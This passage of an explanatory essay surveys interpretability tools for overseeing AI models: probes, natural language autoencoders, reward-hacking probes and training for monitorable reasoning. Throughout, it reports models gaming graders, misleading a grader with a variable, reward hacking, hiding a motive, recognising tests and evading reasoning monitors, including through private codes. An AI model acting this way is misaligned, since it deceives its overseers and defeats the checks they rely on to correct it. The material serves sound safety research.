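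If the commenter is right, the new linear probes should be about as accurate in late rounds as in early ones. If Nanda is right, their accuracy should fall steadily, perhaps even for concepts that nobody trained against. The tasks would have to keep rewarding cheating, because otherwise the model might stop cheating and the probes would have nothing to detect.

### Cheap tools for training, expensive tools for testing

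Nanda points out that even if every linear probe fails, nonlinear probes, activation oracles, or probes for other concepts might still work. McGrath's proposal to train with tools that take little compute and test with ones that take more depends on the testing tools still working after training.

Goodfire's essay suggests using interpretability agents as well as activation oracles for the test. An interpretability agent is an AI system that investigates another model over a long period, choosing its own experiments. Most of the essay's optimism about the proposal rests on a prediction of how capable these agents will become. The essay describes every solution to the problem as hypothetical so far and calls for extensive tests before anyone tries one in a frontier training run.

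McGrath cautions that the most successful tools could fail together because they treat activations as sums of a limited number of directions. Training could change how a model represents a concept so that this description no longer fits. He is more hopeful about activation oracles because they are large networks that can learn to read many more kinds of representation.

However, a tool is not independent just because it is too expensive to use in training. An interpretability agent that relies on probes and sparse autoencoders can still miss whatever they miss, however long it investigates. A tool that is too expensive this year may also become practical to train on next year, and to keep it independent, a developer would have to decide not to train on it even then.

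### Turning activations into text

One candidate for the expensive test is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It learns to describe activations in ordinary language without any labels, so it avoids the main difficulty with retraining a probe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

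1. The verbalizer takes a list of activations *h* from one token and writes a short explanation *z*.
2. The reconstructor reads only *z* and tries to reproduce the original activations.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that give a small squared error, ‖h − reconstruction‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that error further.

To judge the result, they use the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

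share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Before this training, the two copies are first trained on summaries written by another model, which brings the share explained to 0.3 or 0.4. The finished systems reach between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the first step, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a readable explanation. To check the finished systems for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French. This reduced the share explained only slightly, which suggests that the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text.

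The explanations have helped Anthropic investigate its own models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered. Researchers then found training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated foreign-language answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a program after being told not to, and set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model never mentioned in its written output.

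Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognized it was being tested in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never said so. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check these figures directly, because nobody can observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect the belief. Signs of test awareness tended to become less frequent when test prompts were made more realistic. Their frequency also changed in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. These results support comparisons between tests, but do not show that 16% is the true rate. In a test involving blackmail, the tool detected awareness less often than the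 model stated it openly.

### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an audit in which they knew the answer. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, because it had a hidden motive to exploit known errors in reward models. An AI agent using the new tool discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data that had taught it to the model. Anthropic reports that agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, including those with other interpretability tools.

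This is a clear improvement, but an audit that fails more than four times in five is a weak basis for releasing a model. Repeating the audit would help only partly. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but the developer would still have to work out which of the ten conflicting reports was correct.

The audited model also had not been trained against a probe. It had learned to conceal its motive in its answers, but the training that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe did not penalize what its activations revealed. A direct test would be to train a model against a probe until the probe failed, fit a new autoencoder to that model, and check whether the behaviour still appeared in the autoencoder's explanations.

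One reason to expect the tool to do well is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers suspect that its own layers can already read the activations they insert into it. If training moves a concept and the model's later layers learn to read it in its new place, a copy may be able to read it there too.

But the training objective barely rewards the verbalizer for describing features that account for little of the variation in the activations. If a hidden motive accounts for only 0.1% of that variation, describing it perfectly raises the share explained by just 0.001. The choice of layer also matters. Reward-model errors appeared in the descriptions from an autoencoder fitted just before the middle of the audited model, but not in those from one fitted two thirds of the way through. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that some information, such as the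 trigger for a hidden behaviour, may be in a form that a model cannot put into words.

The explanations can be wrong too. They sometimes invent quotations and other details, although their general themes are more reliable. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Readers can easily check a claimed detail against the text, but they can't check a claimed motive that way. The tool is therefore more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for ruling out problems in a model.

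The autoencoder is practical for testing a model but takes too much compute to use for training one. Training an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the finished system writes about 500 tokens to explain the activations at a single token. Running it on everything a frontier model writes during training would be impractical. But Anthropic is trying to reduce the compute it needs, which would also make it easier to train on.

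### What developers now use internals for

In February 2026, Nanda considered interpretability's role in Anthropic's published safety reports experimental and did not think any important conclusion depended on it. By December, the company was planning to rely on interpretability more. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a complete, long-term understanding of neural networks. It has moved much of its effort to research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

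Claude Mythos 5.2 can complete much harder tasks without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Anthropic fears that this will make problems harder to catch from text alone, which is one reason it considers monitoring activations more urgent. It wants to explain incidents such as AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

Goodfire built probes for a related purpose in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which studies three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of tasks for AI agents. The researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, using a broad definition that includes copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. They compared activations on simple, artificial code examples to identify a direction that accompanies reward hacking.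 Their probes detected cases that monitors of written reasoning missed, and also worked on tasks quite unlike the training examples.

High accuracy is easier to achieve when hacking is this common. On tasks where 96% of attempts involve hacking, a detector that flagged every attempt would be right 96% of the time. A more useful test is how many hacks the probe catches at a low false-alarm rate, especially hacks that other monitors miss.

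Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause a training run when hacking appears, and to find faulty or impossible tasks so developers can repair them. It is also studying whether such measures could prevent models from ever learning to hack. Repairing a task removes the reason to cheat on it without adding a probe score to the reward.

Still, the probe would influence what the model learns. Suppose 100 tasks reward cheating, and the probe detects cheating on 80 of them. Once the developer fixes those 80 tasks, cheating earns reward only on the 20 where the probe missed it. This creates much weaker pressure against the probe than using it to score every answer would, and the fixes may prevent far more cheating than they leave behind. But the probe would probably miss most of the cheating that remains, so the developer would need another monitor to look for it.

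### Training for informative reasoning

Another approach tries to make a model easier to check without using any monitor in training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward written reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows it. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and answer. Each piece of reasoning receives

reward = [log p(answer given its own reasoning) − log(average p(answer) over all the sampled reasoning)] ÷ length of the answer

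Suppose the model writes two pieces of reasoning, and the first is followed by a one-token answer. If that token has a probability of 0.8 after the first piece and 0.2 after the second, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the token is equally likely after both, the reasoning is uninformative about the choice and the reward is zero. The method treats the most informative quarter of the samples alike, so that training concentrates on the rest.

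A model could exploit this reward with a private code, such as starting its reasoning with "Well" whenever it is about to cheat. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model for changing which answers it gives after a given piece of reasoning. The reward for information adjusts only how the model writes its reasoning, and the penalty adjusts only how it writes its answers.

They tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. One had been trained on programming problems with a reward for evading a reasoning monitor. Another had been trained on documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and warned that a monitor would read its reasoning.

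| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Programming:** answers that cheat | 86% | 27% |
| Share of cheating that the monitor catches | 1% | 37% |
| Undetected cheating, as a share of all answers | about 85% | about 17% |
| **Customer service:** false denials when there is a defect | 56% | 25% |
| Share of false denials that the monitor catches | 40% | 93% |
| Undetected false denials, as a share of these cases | about 34% | about 2% |

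The programming model's reasoning became much longer, but length explains little of the improvement. A comparison model trained only to write more reached the same length, and the monitor caught only 4% of its cheating. The recovery was incomplete, though, because the customer-service model still denied defects more often than it had before reading the documents, when the rate was less than 1%.

Much of the improvement in programming came from better behaviour rather than more honest accounts of bad behaviour. The model more often wrote reasoning that led to correct code, and its rate of correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. The remaining cheating was also easier to detect.

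In models whose reasoning had not been deliberately damaged, training on the text also made linear probes on the activations better at predicting whether an answer would be safe. On one set of harmful requests, the probes' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 71% to 80%. When training omitted the penalty against private codes, accuracy fell to 60%, even though the model gave far fewer unsafe answers. Training reasoning to be more informative can therefore make a probe more or less accurate, even when the model isn't trained against that probe.

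These results show that training can undo some obfuscation without giving the model a particular monitor to fool. The reward is still a proxy, and Anwar and colleagues say researchers need to test whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. None of the damaged models had been trained against an activation probe, so we don't know whether the method could make a broken probe work again.

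The method also rewards information about what a model will do, which does not always explain why. A model that behaves well only because it has recognized a test could earn the reward by writing that it will solve the problem honestly and then doing so.
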